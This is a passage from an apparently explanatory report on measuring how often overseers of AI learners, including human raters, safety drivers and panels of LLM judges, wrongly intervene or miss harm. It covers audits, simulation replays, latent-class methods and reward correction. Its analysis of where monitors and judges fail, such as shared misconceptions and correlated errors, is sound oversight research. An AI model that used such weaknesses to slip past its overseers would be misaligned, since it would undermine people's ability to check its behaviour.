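Engineers need both figures because neither determines the other. If the overseer had left only 2,000 actions alone, again with 1% of them harmful, the false share would still be 70%, but the false-alarm rate would be 26%. The false share describes the quality of a data set made up of interventions. HG-DAgger, for example, stores only corrected steps, so 70% of the corrections it learned from would be needless. Youden's index uses the false-alarm rate, which describes how often good behaviour gets punished. In the original example, the overseer catches 300 of 500 harmful actions, so J is 0.60 − 0.034, or about 0.57, which is enough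 for a learner to improve if the overseer's errors are random.

**Unequal chances.** Engineers may hesitate to run actions that look dangerous, even in a sandbox. Say that half of the 1,000 blocked actions look mild and half look dangerous. The engineers run one in five of the mild ones and one in fifty of the dangerous ones. Of the 100 mild-looking actions they run, 90 prove harmless, as do 5 of the 10 dangerous-looking ones. The raw share of harmless actions is 95 out of 110, or 86%, which is too high because mild actions dominate the sample. *Inverse-probability weighting* corrects this by counting each result as one divided by its chance of selection:

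```
false alarms  ≈  90 × 5  +  5 × 50  =  700
```

The estimate is 70% again, but it is less precise. Each dangerous-looking action in the sample now represents fifty, so the margin of error is about 16 points, even though the engineers ran ten more actions than before.

The split also helps show whether the overseer was too cautious. About 10% of the mild-looking actions and 50% of the dangerous-looking ones were harmful. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, she should intervene whenever the risk is above 1%, so she was right to stop both kinds. If a miss is only four times as bad, the threshold is 20%, and she was too cautious in stopping the mild-looking actions.

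When misses are very harmful, a small audit cannot show that interventions are overcautious. Even if all 100 sampled actions proved harmless, the true share of harmful ones could still be about 3% at the 95% confidence level, three times the 1% threshold. The engineers would need about 300 harmless results in a row to rule out a risk above 1%.

**Assumptions behind the weights.** In a planned audit, the engineers set the chances of selection themselves, so the weights are correct. Anyone who relies on existing logs has to estimate how likely each case was to go ahead. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) combines such weights with a model that predicts the missing outcomes. The resulting estimate is *doubly robust*, meaning that it is accurate in large samples if either the weights or the predictions are right. The approach assumes that the decisions depended only on recorded information,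 so it would not hold for the judge who was influenced by tattoos that the records omit.

It also requires what *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) calls strict overlap, meaning here that every kind of case has some chance of going ahead. If a driver takes over at every lane change in fog, the logs contain no outcomes from letting the car continue, so there is nothing to weight. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* discusses how standard corrections can fail even when the records include everything the decision-maker saw, and gaps like this are one reason. A planned audit has the same gap if the engineers exempt the most frightening cases. If they never run 100 of the 1,000 blocked actions and 70% of the rest prove harmless, the overall share of false alarms could be anywhere from 63% to 73%, before any sampling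 error.

The draw that selects actions for a sandbox audit has to come after the overseer flags them. If she knows beforehand that an action will run in a sandbox, she may flag it more freely or not bother to flag it, and the audit would then not measure how she usually flags. Sandbox results can also be misleading, because a command that deletes an unused file in the copy may delete one that a customer needs in the real system.

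Delayed review replaces the outcome with somebody's opinion of it. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses this approach for neurological patients whose treatment decisions prevented anyone from seeing whether they would have recovered. Where the outcome is uncertain, experts estimate what it would have been, and the study treats their estimates as imperfect but clinically meaningful. Random selection offers no protection against a misconception that the reviewer shares with the overseer. (Comparing several overseers who disagree can expose some of these errors, under further assumptions.)

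### Replaying a driver's takeover

Self-driving companies cannot let a flagged manoeuvre play out on a public road, so they simulate it. Google's 2015 disengagement report to California's regulator covered about 424,000 miles of testing and listed 69 occasions on which a test driver had taken over for safety. In simulation, 13 of these would have ended in contact with another object, and the other 56 (81%) would not have.

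Google's project later became Waymo, which published a much larger set of results in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020). The results cover 6.1 million miles in the Phoenix area, nearly all driven in 2019 with a trained operator behind the wheel. In simulations of what would have happened without the operator's takeover, 27 cases ended in contact and more than 99.9% did not. The paper does not give the total, but these figures imply more than 27,000 takeovers. The cars also had 20 real contacts. In two of these, the operator had already taken over, and simulation suggested the impact would otherwise have been worse. Those two are counted as simulated, so the published totals are 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts.

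The share of takeovers with simulated contact was thus 19% in Google's report and below 0.1% in Waymo's, but the reports counted different kinds of takeovers, so the gap does not show that Waymo's drivers had become jumpier. Google listed only takeovers that counted as safety-related under California's rules. Schwall and colleagues counted every time the automated mode ended, and say that only a tiny fraction of these cases had to do with safety. Their count could include a driver taking the wheel at the end of a shift, which is not a false alarm because the driver isn't responding to a perceived danger. Without a count of the takeovers meant to prevent harm, we can learn almost nothing about false alarms from the 99.9% of Waymo takeovers without simulated contact.

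To simulate what would have happened without a takeover, the Waymo team gave the driving software the sensor recordings and the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the driver intervened, then let it drive on for a few seconds. They used the software version that had been in the car at the time. They checked whether the simulated car ever overlapped with the recorded position of another road user.

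An overlap can be spurious. In the researchers' example, the car starts slowing for a pedestrian who doesn't intend to cross, so the driver takes over and resumes the original speed. The car behind has no reason to brake. In the replay, the software keeps slowing the car, and the recorded car behind runs into it, though a real driver would have slowed too. Wherever the researchers found an overlap, they therefore replaced the other road user's recorded movements with a model of how a person would brake or swerve.

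This correction works in only one direction. If the first pass shows no overlap, the other road users keep the movements they made after the takeover. Suppose the driver takes the wheel and sounds the horn, and a van reversing into her path stops. In the replay the van still stops, although nobody has sounded a horn, so the simulation shows no contact and a justified takeover looks needless.

The results also depend on assumptions about other people. In one of Waymo's simulated collisions, a car was coming the wrong way down the road late at night. The Waymo car braked to a stop, and the other car hit it at 29 mph. The researchers assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to react. If they had assumed an alert driver, the same takeover might have counted as a false alarm.

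Waymo's published results used a single predicted response for each situation. *Fractional Collisions* (Roy-Singh, Kolekar and colleagues, 2025), from the self-driving company Nuro, uses a range of responses instead. The paper describes the replay of safety drivers' takeovers as the best-known use of this kind of simulation. Its method runs each conflict with many possible reaction times and braking strengths, calculates the severity of each resulting crash, and weights the results by how common each reaction is. A conflict that would end in a crash for 30% of drivers counts as 0.3 of a collision.

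The researchers tested the method on recordings of human drivers, because takeovers cut off the scenes they most wanted to see. For 82 scenes that included 17 crashes, the fractions added up to 17.15. For 168 dashboard-camera scenes that included 131 crashes, they added up to 79. The researchers attribute much of this shortfall to crashes being far more common in the second collection than in ordinary driving.

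The researchers replayed 250,000 miles of test-fleet recordings with one release of Nuro's software and found six conflicts caused by the software that had some risk of a crash with another vehicle. Together, the six amounted to 0.4 expected collisions with injuries and 1.7 with property damage. These figures measure the risk from the software, and the researchers do not report how many takeovers were needless. Road users in the replays sometimes behave unrealistically, which inflates the risk. The researchers accept this because they would rather investigate a harmless conflict than overlook a dangerous one. An auditor who used the same settings to count false alarms would find too few, because some needless takeovers would look justified.

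A replay becomes less reliable the longer it runs. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) recommends keeping the surroundings fixed only for questions about the first second or so after the car's action changes, because other drivers take about that long to react.

Companies still rely heavily on simulation to decide whether a car is ready. *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (Axios, 2026) reports that Zoox, whose robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals, relied more on simulation and analysis than Waymo did. In *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026), reposted by CleanTechnica, Zoox says it replays fleet recordings through its latest software, with extra attention to rare and dangerous events. It also searches invented scenarios for likely crashes, then weights the results by how often its fleet meets such conditions. As in the sandbox audit, a sample chosen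 for its danger needs weights before it can represent ordinary driving. Human drivers still monitor the software in converted test cars before Zoox approves it for driverless use. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) similarly states that neither simulation nor real driving is enough by itself.

### When the replay shows no collision

A takeover can be justified by the risk at the time even if the simulated car goes on to hit nothing. In one of Nuro's simulated conflicts, the car turned right into a road and then stopped for no reason in front of approaching traffic. The driver behind had an estimated 91.5% chance of avoiding a collision and an 8.5% chance of one that caused injury. Taking over would be right if such a collision is more than about 11 times as bad as a needless takeover, which it surely is. Yet a simulation with one typical driver would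 probably show no collision, and could show none in a thousand such cases, even though about 85 of them would have ended in injury.

Good drivers also act before a conflict develops. Waymo (2026) describes a model of a competent driver who anticipates risks and avoids conflicts, whereas many older models cover only last-second reactions. A safety driver who takes over when a van begins to edge out of a side street is driving this way, and her takeover is not a mistake just because the van then waits.

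Contact is also a narrow definition of harm. An audit that counts only simulated contacts would label a takeover a false alarm even if it kept the car from passing within a hand's width of a cyclist or running a red light at an empty junction. Schwall and colleagues looked for near misses as well as collisions when they analysed takeovers, and Zoox tracks near misses and breaches of road rules alongside its estimated crash rates.

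Raw counts of takeovers are even harder to interpret. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, used California's figures to criticise Nuro, whose cars averaged 2,044 miles per takeover in 2024 and 646 in 2025. Drivers took over 244 times in 157,561 miles in 2025. The software may have got worse, the routes may have become harder, or the drivers may have become more willing to step in, and we can't tell which from the count alone.

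California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) describes the takeover reports as "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". In its *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), the department proposed replacing them with more precise measures. The rules it adopted in April, announced in its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), focus on system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking. Those measures depend less on a driver's readiness to intervene, but they also make it harder for outsiders to estimate how often drivers intervene needlessly.

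### Reporting a range

If nobody can run, review or credibly simulate the stopped actions, the estimate should be a range. For the overseer with 1,000 interventions, the false share could be anything from 0 to 100%, but the false-alarm rate has a much narrower range. Even if every intervention was needless, she stopped 1,000 harmless actions and left 19,800 alone, so the rate cannot exceed 1,000/20,800, or 4.8%. This limit requires no assumption about the stopped actions and depends only slightly on the count of misses. If 5% of the untouched actions had been harmful instead of 1%, the limit would be 5.0%.

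The range is narrow because she rarely intervenes. New York's judges detained more than a quarter of defendants, and the same calculation gives them a false-alarm rate anywhere from 0 to 30%.

Extra assumptions can narrow a range of estimates, provided that readers can see how much the result depends on them. Kleinberg and colleagues used differences in judges' leniency to learn about defendants whom a stricter judge would have detained. For people whom even the most lenient fifth of judges would have jailed, they tried increasingly pessimistic assumptions, up to assuming that all of them would have missed court if released. Under that assumption, the algorithm still achieved 44.2% of the original reduction in detention, with nearly a fifth fewer people in jail and no more missed court dates. When the researchers held detentions constant instead, 58.3% of the original reduction in missed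 court dates remained.

Under that assumption, detentions could fall only if judges had jailed some people who were less likely to miss court than others they released. So at least some of the judges' errors must have come from misjudging who was riskier, not just from a low threshold for detention.

A range can also guide the next round of data collection. *Hidden Tails* (2026) bounds the average loss in the worst cases when some outcomes are hidden, then ranks the hidden outcomes by how much uncertainty revealing each would remove relative to the resources required. The same approach would improve the sandbox audit, where the engineers ran 100 mild-looking actions and only 10 dangerous-looking ones. If both kinds take the same resources to run, splitting the 110 runs into about 41 mild-looking actions and 69 dangerous-looking ones would reduce the margin of error on the false share from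 16 percentage points to 7 or 8.

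## Estimating error rates from overseers who disagree

A company that cannot run or replay a stopped action can still ask several people to judge it. Suppose three overseers review the same thousand actions, and one often objects when the other two approve. Their verdicts together are evidence of how accurate each overseer is, even if nobody knows which actions were acceptable. Statisticians have estimated error rates this way since the 1970s, but the results depend heavily on how the overseers' mistakes are related.

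### Error rates without an answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, worked on patient records, where observers make mistakes and the true answer is often unavailable. Their method estimates an *error table* for each observer. For an overseer who either flags an action or lets it pass, the table contains the share of acceptable actions she flags and the share of unacceptable actions she flags. The algorithm has four steps:

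1. Guess whether each action is acceptable, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true, and count how often each overseer flagged each kind of action. This gives the error tables and b, the share of actions that are unacceptable.
3. Use the tables to calculate the probability that each action is unacceptable.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, with these probabilities in place of the guesses, until the numbers stop changing.

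Step 3 gives more weight to the verdicts of overseers who seem more accurate:

```
U = b       × product of P(each overseer's verdict | unacceptable)
A = (1 − b) × product of P(each overseer's verdict | acceptable)

P(unacceptable) = U / (U + A)
```

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo judge the same 1,000 actions, of which 200 are unacceptable. All three catch 90% of the unacceptable actions. Ana and Ben flag 5% of the acceptable ones, and Cleo flags 30%. If their verdicts occur exactly as often as these rates predict, the algorithm produces the following estimates from the verdicts alone.

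| Stage | False-alarm rate, Ana and Ben | False-alarm rate, Cleo | Share of actions unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 3.6% | 28.0% | 21.9% |
| After one revision | 4.3% | 29.1% | 21.3% |
| Final estimates | 5% | 30% | 20% |

The majority vote treats any two flags alike. Under the final estimates, an action that only Ana and Ben flag has a 92% chance of being unacceptable, while one that only Ben and Cleo flag has a 59% chance.

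With small samples, the algorithm often estimates error rates of exactly 0 or 1, which Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic consider implausible (*Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, 2023). For example, an overseer who happened to raise no false alarms on 20 acceptable actions would get an estimated false-alarm rate of zero. Their software instead uses a weak prior that raters are right 60% of the time, which counts about as much as eight earlier verdicts for each true category.

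The method needs at least three overseers if all the actions come from one group. Three yes-or-no verdicts can combine in eight ways, and the frequencies of these combinations must add up to 100%, so seven of them are free to vary. That matches the number of unknowns, which are two error rates for each overseer and the share of actions that are unacceptable. Two overseers would give only three free frequencies for five unknowns.

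### Two overseers and two groups of actions

A company with only two overseers can make up the shortfall by having them judge two groups of actions. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed how to do this for medical tests. Each group supplies three free frequencies, making six in total. If the tests have the same error rates in both groups, there are six unknowns: four error rates and the share of people with the disease in each group. In general, R tests in S groups give

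```
free frequencies = (2^R − 1) · S
unknowns         = 2R + S
```

Hui and Walter applied the method to two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine, using results from 555 people in a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 people at a sanatorium in Missouri. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had tuberculosis. They estimated false-positive rates of 0.7% for the Mantoux and 1.6% for the Tine, and miss rates of 3.4% and 3.1%.

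For overseers, the two groups could be actions by an early version of the learner and by a later one. The share of unacceptable actions must differ between the groups, because otherwise the second group adds no new information. The overseers' error rates must also be the same in both groups, which is doubtful if the later learner's mistakes are subtler.

The equations also have a mirror-image solution, in which every acceptable action counts as unacceptable and the error rates change to match. To rule it out, the company has to assume that at least one overseer does better than chance, meaning that her Youden's index is positive. Because the number of unknowns equals the number of free frequencies, the company usually has no information left over to test the method's assumptions.

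### Three overseers with the same misconception

Both methods assume that the overseers' mistakes are *conditionally independent*, meaning that among actions that are all acceptable, or all unacceptable, one overseer's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. Hui and Walter thought this reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, though their own example used two skin tests. Their estimated miss rates agreed well with results from 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by laboratory culture, but those patients came from the same sanatorium study, and the comparison didn't test the estimates of false positives.

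Estimated error rates can be badly wrong when overseers' errors are not independent. Suppose three overseers judge 1,000 answers, of which 300 are about household chemicals. On every topic, 10% of the answers are unacceptable. All three overseers reject every answer about chemicals and judge the other 700 correctly, so they all reject the same 370 answers. Dawid and Skene's algorithm estimates that 37% of the answers are unacceptable and that each overseer's error rate is zero. Actually, 10% are unacceptable, and each overseer rejects 270 of the 900 acceptable answers, a false-alarm rate of 30%.

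Adding a fourth overseer who judges every answer correctly doesn't help. She approves the 270 good answers about chemicals, which the algorithm classifies as unacceptable. The algorithm therefore estimates that she misses 270 of 370 unacceptable answers, or 73%, which makes the only accurate overseer appear to be the worst.

A company makes a similar error when it treats its most senior overseer as infallible. Walter and Irwig warn against assuming that a senior clinician always makes the right diagnosis, because this biases the estimated error rates of everyone else.

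Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove a more general result for panels of language models whose errors may depend on each other in any way. Without further assumptions, the models' answers are compatible with any share of positive cases from 0 to 100%, because a panel whose answers are unrelated to the truth could produce any pattern of agreement, whatever the true share. The range stays the same even if we assume that positive cases get at least as many positive answers as negative cases do, because such a panel also meets that assumption.

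### AI judges that make the same mistakes

Companies increasingly use several language models as judges in place of human raters. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested whether models from different developers make different mistakes, using nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the main experiment, the judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as correct.

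To measure how much the judges' errors overlapped, Kohli calculated an effective number of independent judges:

```
effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) · r)
```

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the effective number is 2.2. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Human annotators' errors overlapped less. Kohli estimated that ten human labels were worth between four and six independent ones.

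Some of the overlap must come from questions that are hard for everyone. But even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 independent ones. Dawid and Skene's algorithm did not fix this. It was right on 70.7% of the questions in the main experiment, while a majority vote was right on 72.0%. On another data set, it beat the majority vote by 0.8 percentage points.

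Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found stronger overlap in the errors of newer models. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two responses in 91% to 93% of cases on a general test. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. On a set of safety comparisons, the correlation was 0.60. The judges averaged 71% accuracy on this set, but their majority vote was right only 68% of the time. Three independent judges with 71% accuracy would have reached about 80% by majority vote.

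Mistakes in the reference labels could explain part of this result, because three good judges will all seem to make the same error when a label is wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly flipping up to 10% of the labels hardly changed the correlation among ten weaker models, but those models made many more errors of their own. For judges that are right 92% of the time, a few wrong labels could account for much of the apparent overlap in errors.

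Using a different kind of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and specialised decision models tended to err on the same cases. Possible causes were shared training data, overly literal reading and unstated conventions, but the study could not distinguish between them. Hossain and colleagues reduced the overlap in errors by combining judges of different strengths. Adding five small open models to six frontier models raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8 on the general test, because the small models made different mistakes. But the three strongest judges alone were more accurate than this mixed panel (93.3% versus 91.5%). The effective number measures how much the judges' errors overlap, not how often they err, so a panel with a high effective number can still be inaccurate.

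### What an expert sample adds

In the chemicals example, a company could discover the shared misconception by asking experts to label a small random sample. Of 50 randomly chosen rejections, they would find about 36 acceptable. Hossain and colleagues likewise recommend using a small trusted sample to estimate the judges' accuracy and identify their shared mistakes.

The experts must not share the misconception, and they should not know the original verdicts. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the labelling form showed the AI judge's verdict, which could have made people more likely to agree with it, and the sample was too small to rule out an effect of ten percentage points.

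Once an expert sample has established how often an overseer errs, the company can correct her later verdicts. Suppose she flags 5.9% of actions. Her *sensitivity*, the share of harmful actions she flags, is 95%. Her *specificity*, the share of acceptable actions she leaves alone, is also 95%, so her false-alarm rate is 5%. If b is the share of actions that are harmful, the flags come from two sources:

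```
flagged share = sensitivity · b + false-alarm rate · (1 − b)
```

Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, point out that the flagged share is itself a bad estimate of b, and they give the correction. Solving the equation for b produces

```
b = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)
  = (0.059 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05)
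  = 0.01
```

The overseer who stopped 590 of 10,000 actions intervened on 5.9% of them. Only 1% of actions are harmful, and this overseer stops 5% of the harmless ones, so false alarms make up 0.05 × 0.99, or 4.95%, of all actions. The false share of interventions is therefore 0.0495/0.059, or 84%. The company can work out these figures without running any of the stopped actions.

The result is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 4%, the harmful share would be 2.1%, but at 6% the formula would give a negative number. The denominator is Youden's index, so the correction also becomes unstable when an overseer is barely better than chance, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes.

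### Uncertainty in the expert sample

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the correction to AI judges and include the uncertainty in the experts' sample. If p is the flagged share among n actions, and the experts have labelled m₀ acceptable and m₁ harmful actions, then

```
variance of b ≈ [ p(1 − p)/n
                  + (1 − b)² · spec(1 − spec)/m₀
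                  + b² · sens(1 − sens)/m₁ ] / J²
```

where J is Youden's index. When harm is rare, b² is tiny, so the number of harmful actions in the sample hardly matters. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate. The table applies the formula to the overseer above, with n = 10,000 and m₁ = 100.

| Acceptable actions labelled by experts | Margin of error on the 1% estimate |
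|---|---|
| 100 | ±4.7 points |
| 1,000 | ±1.6 points |
| 10,000 | ±0.7 points |

A company that can afford 1,000 expert labels would do better without the correction. If experts label 1,000 random actions and find ten harmful, the direct estimate is 1%, with a margin of error of only 0.6 percentage points. Lee and colleagues calculate that, for an overseer with 95% sensitivity and specificity, the correction is more precise than direct labelling only when the harmful share is between about 6% and 94%. They also tested seven AI judges on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and none was accurate enough to beat direct labelling by people.

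The correction is most useful when the company already has error rates and wants to reuse them. Lee and colleagues show that it stays accurate when the share of harmful actions changes, as long as the overseer treats each kind of action as before. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) confirmed this in simulations. The correction's average bias stayed below 0.7 percentage points, while a method based on the judge's graded scores was off by up to 14 points. But the graded method's confidence intervals were about nine times narrower, and it may be the better choice when the expert sample resembles the new cases.

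An overseer's error rates may change as the learner changes during training. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a verifier caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. It also rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. Error rates measured on easy problems would not hold for a learner that had moved on to hard ones. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) points out that a larger expert sample narrows the interval but still relies on the assumption that the error rates carry over.

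Recent studies of AI judges include both careful use and failures. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to estimate how often different reviewers of a scientific paper made similar points. The judge had recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The study accounted for the uncertainty in both figures and set any negative estimate to zero. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one specificity was based on only three labels, and three of the four corrected estimates were negative. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge flagged nothing in a batch where people confirmed 23 defects, and the correction cannot recover defects when the flagged share is zero.

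If experts can establish only a minimum for each rate, the company should report a range. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer derive

```
(flagged share + min. specificity − 1) / min. specificity  ≤  b  ≤  flagged share / min. sensitivity
```

with limits at 0 and 1. If both rates are at least 95%, the harmful share lies between 0.9% and 6.2%, and the false share of interventions could be anything from 0 to 84%. A guarantee that an overseer is "at least 95% accurate" on each kind of action therefore says very little about how many of her interventions are needless when harm is rare.

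### Poor discrimination or deliberate caution

You can't tell from a high false-alarm rate alone whether an overseer is bad at distinguishing real problems from harmless actions or intervenes on too little evidence. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, studied the same question for radiologists who diagnose pneumonia. They used cases assigned to radiologists almost at random, so differences in diagnoses could not simply reflect some radiologists having sicker patients.

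In *Selection with Skills*, a talk on this research, Chan reported that radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also had more missed cases among the patients they declared healthy. If the radiologists had differed only in caution, those who diagnosed more often would have missed fewer cases, so they must also have differed in skill.

The same reasoning applies to overseers. Suppose Dina and Ella each receive 1,000 randomly assigned actions, 100 of them harmful. Both consider a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm, and both set their criterion to minimise expected loss. Dina's discriminability (d′) is 3 and Ella's is 1.5.

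| Overseer | Actions stopped | Harmful actions missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | 153 | 7 | 60 |
| Ella | 281 | 23 | 204 |

Ella stops more actions and still misses more harm. She isn't overcautious, because a weaker overseer who worries about missing harm should stop more of the doubtful cases.

The last column isn't in the company's records, but the company can calculate the difference between the two overseers' false alarms. An overseer's false alarms equal her stops minus the harmful actions she caught. Random assignment gives both overseers about the same number of harmful actions, so Ella's extra false alarms are her extra stops plus her extra misses: 128 + 16 = 144. The company needs no information about the stopped actions, as long as misses eventually come to light. But it can calculate only the difference, because false alarms that both overseers always raise cancel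 out.

In the model that Chan, Gentzkow and Yu estimated, radiologists regarded a missed pneumonia as worse than a needless diagnosis, and less skilled radiologists responded by diagnosing on weaker evidence. Differences in skill could explain 39% of the variation in diagnostic decisions. Policies that improved skill worked better than uniform guidelines, and the example suggests why. If the company ordered Ella to stop no more actions than Dina, Ella's misses would rise from 23 to about 40 and her total loss by about 12%.

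Data can separate an overseer's skill at recognizing harm from her readiness to intervene, if cases are assigned almost at random and misses become visible. But she may have a low threshold for intervening because she exaggerates how bad a miss would be, overestimates how common harm is, or follows a strict rule her employer wrote. Her decisions may be identical in all three cases.

### Whether behaviour reveals what the overseer wants

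Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of observed behaviour can settle such questions by itself. They model a person as a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into actions and contains all her biases. An observer sees only the actions, and for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

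An overseer who rejects every answer about chemicals may want safe answers and wrongly believe that these are dangerous. She may instead dislike answers about chemicals and be making no mistakes. She may even want dangerous answers and be so irrational that she always chooses the opposite of what she wants. All three explanations predict the same verdicts on every future answer, so observing more of her verdicts cannot show which one is correct.

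Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest description does not solve the problem if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. One of the simplest descriptions is that the person wants to do exactly what she does and does it perfectly. Reversing both the reward function and the planner also adds almost nothing to the program's length, so simplicity can hardly distinguish what a person wants from the opposite. The argument depends on a "reasonable" programming language, which the paper defines only loosely. Its claim that realistic descriptions of people are more complex is a conjecture supported by qualitative arguments.

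They conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what people plausibly want and how they typically go wrong. People evidently share many of these assumptions, because they often agree about who is behaving irrationally. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu make one such assumption when they model radiologists as trying to reduce the harm from their mistakes.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) are more optimistic in *Human irrationality*. They find that a person with systematic biases can reveal more about what she wants than a perfectly rational person, if the observer models the biases correctly. For example, a short-sighted driver may act differently under two goals that would lead a perfect planner to act the same way. But treating systematic biases as random noise can be worse than not learning from the person at all. These results show how valuable a correct model of an overseer's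 errors would be, but not how to get one from her behaviour alone, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument stands.

A company can run experiments to help distinguish an overseer's mistakes from her preferences. It can ask her to look again, tell her a relevant fact, or explain the consequences of each kind of mistake, and then see whether her verdict changes. Telling raters a tweet's probable dialect changed some of their verdicts, which suggests that those verdicts reflected a wrong belief rather than a settled preference. This interpretation assumes that a better-informed judgement is closer to what the rater wants, which few people would dispute.

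If a company defines harm by outcomes, such as a crash or a deleted file, it can count an overseer's false alarms without knowing what she wants. The philosophical problem of knowing what she wants remains when "acceptable" can only be defined as what people would approve of.

### Raters with different standards

When groups of raters disagree because they have different standards, there may be no single true label to estimate. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, for example, toxicity labels varied with raters' racist beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People within one culture also disagree about what rationality requires, and the same person's answers can change with the order of the questions.

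Dawid and Skene's algorithm treats such differences as errors. Suppose seven raters judge 1,000 answers, and 300 of the answers name a toxic mixture. Four strict raters reject all 300, while three lenient raters accept them. All seven agree on the rest, rejecting 70 answers and accepting 630. Starting from the majority vote, the algorithm estimates that the strict raters make no errors and that the lenient ones miss 81% of unacceptable answers. If a lenient rater replaced a strict one, it would estimate that the lenient raters make no errors and that the strict ones have a false-alarm rate of 32%. Further iterations don't change either estimate, because giving the majority an error rate of exactly zero rules out any other labels.

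The answers and the two standards are the same in both cases, and only the panel's membership has changed. Pullin and colleagues accordingly say their software estimates the true category only to the extent that one exists. A company should therefore compare the verdicts of different groups of raters before combining them. If the groups differ consistently on a topic, somebody has to choose a standard before anyone can calculate a false-alarm rate.

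### Comparing the methods

| Method | Data needed | Key assumption | Can it detect a misconception that all overseers share? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dawid and Skene | Verdicts from at least three overseers on the same cases | Mistakes are independent once the true label is fixed | No; the overseers appear faultless |
| Hui and Walter | Verdicts from two overseers on two groups of cases with different shares of harm | Mistakes are independent, and error rates are the same in both groups | No |
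| Random assignment, as for the radiologists | Comparable cases for each overseer and a later record of misses | Misses come to light | No; shared false alarms cancel out |
| Expert-labelled sample | Expert labels for random samples of flagged and unflagged cases | The experts apply the right standard correctly | Yes, unless the experts share it |
| Rogan and Gladen | The flagged share, plus error rates from an expert sample | The error rates also hold for the new cases | Only if the expert sample has already exposed it |
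| Range from minimum accuracy | The flagged share, plus proven minimums for sensitivity and specificity | The minimums also hold for the new cases | Only if the evidence for the minimums has exposed it |
| Letting a random sample through | Outcomes of randomly chosen flagged actions | The test setting matches the real one | Yes, if the harm is observable |
| Simulation | Recordings from before each intervention and a simulator | Simulated people and machines react realistically | Yes, unless the simulator contains the same misconception |

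## Correcting training for known error rates

A company that has estimated how often its overseer errs can adjust the training signal to compensate. Extra training does not seem to fully substitute for this correction. In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, two small Qwen models trained on school mathematics with deliberately corrupted verdicts stayed less accurate than with clean verdicts, even when they wrote many more answers per question.

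### Rescaling the reward

When an approval earns 1 and a rejection 0, acceptable answers earn 1 − f on average and unacceptable ones earn m, where f is the overseer's false-alarm rate and m her miss rate. The gap between these averages is J. Subtracting m moves the lower average to 0, and dividing by J moves the upper one to 1:

```
corrected reward = (reward − m) / J,    J = 1 − f − m

average for acceptable answers    = (1 − f − m) / J = 1
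average for unacceptable answers  = (m − m) / J     = 0
```

If an overseer approves 70% of acceptable answers and 10% of unacceptable ones, J is 0.6, and the correction counts each approval as 1.5 and each rejection as −0.17. The correction is unbiased, so each answer earns on average what a perfect overseer would have given it, but only if the two rates are right and her errors are random.

Dividing rewards by J multiplies their variance by 1/J², which is about 2.8 when J is 0.6 and 25 when J is 0.2. It also multiplies the gap between the rewards for acceptable and unacceptable answers by 1/J. This restores the size of the signal but adds no information, so the learner needs as many answers as before to tell the two kinds apart.

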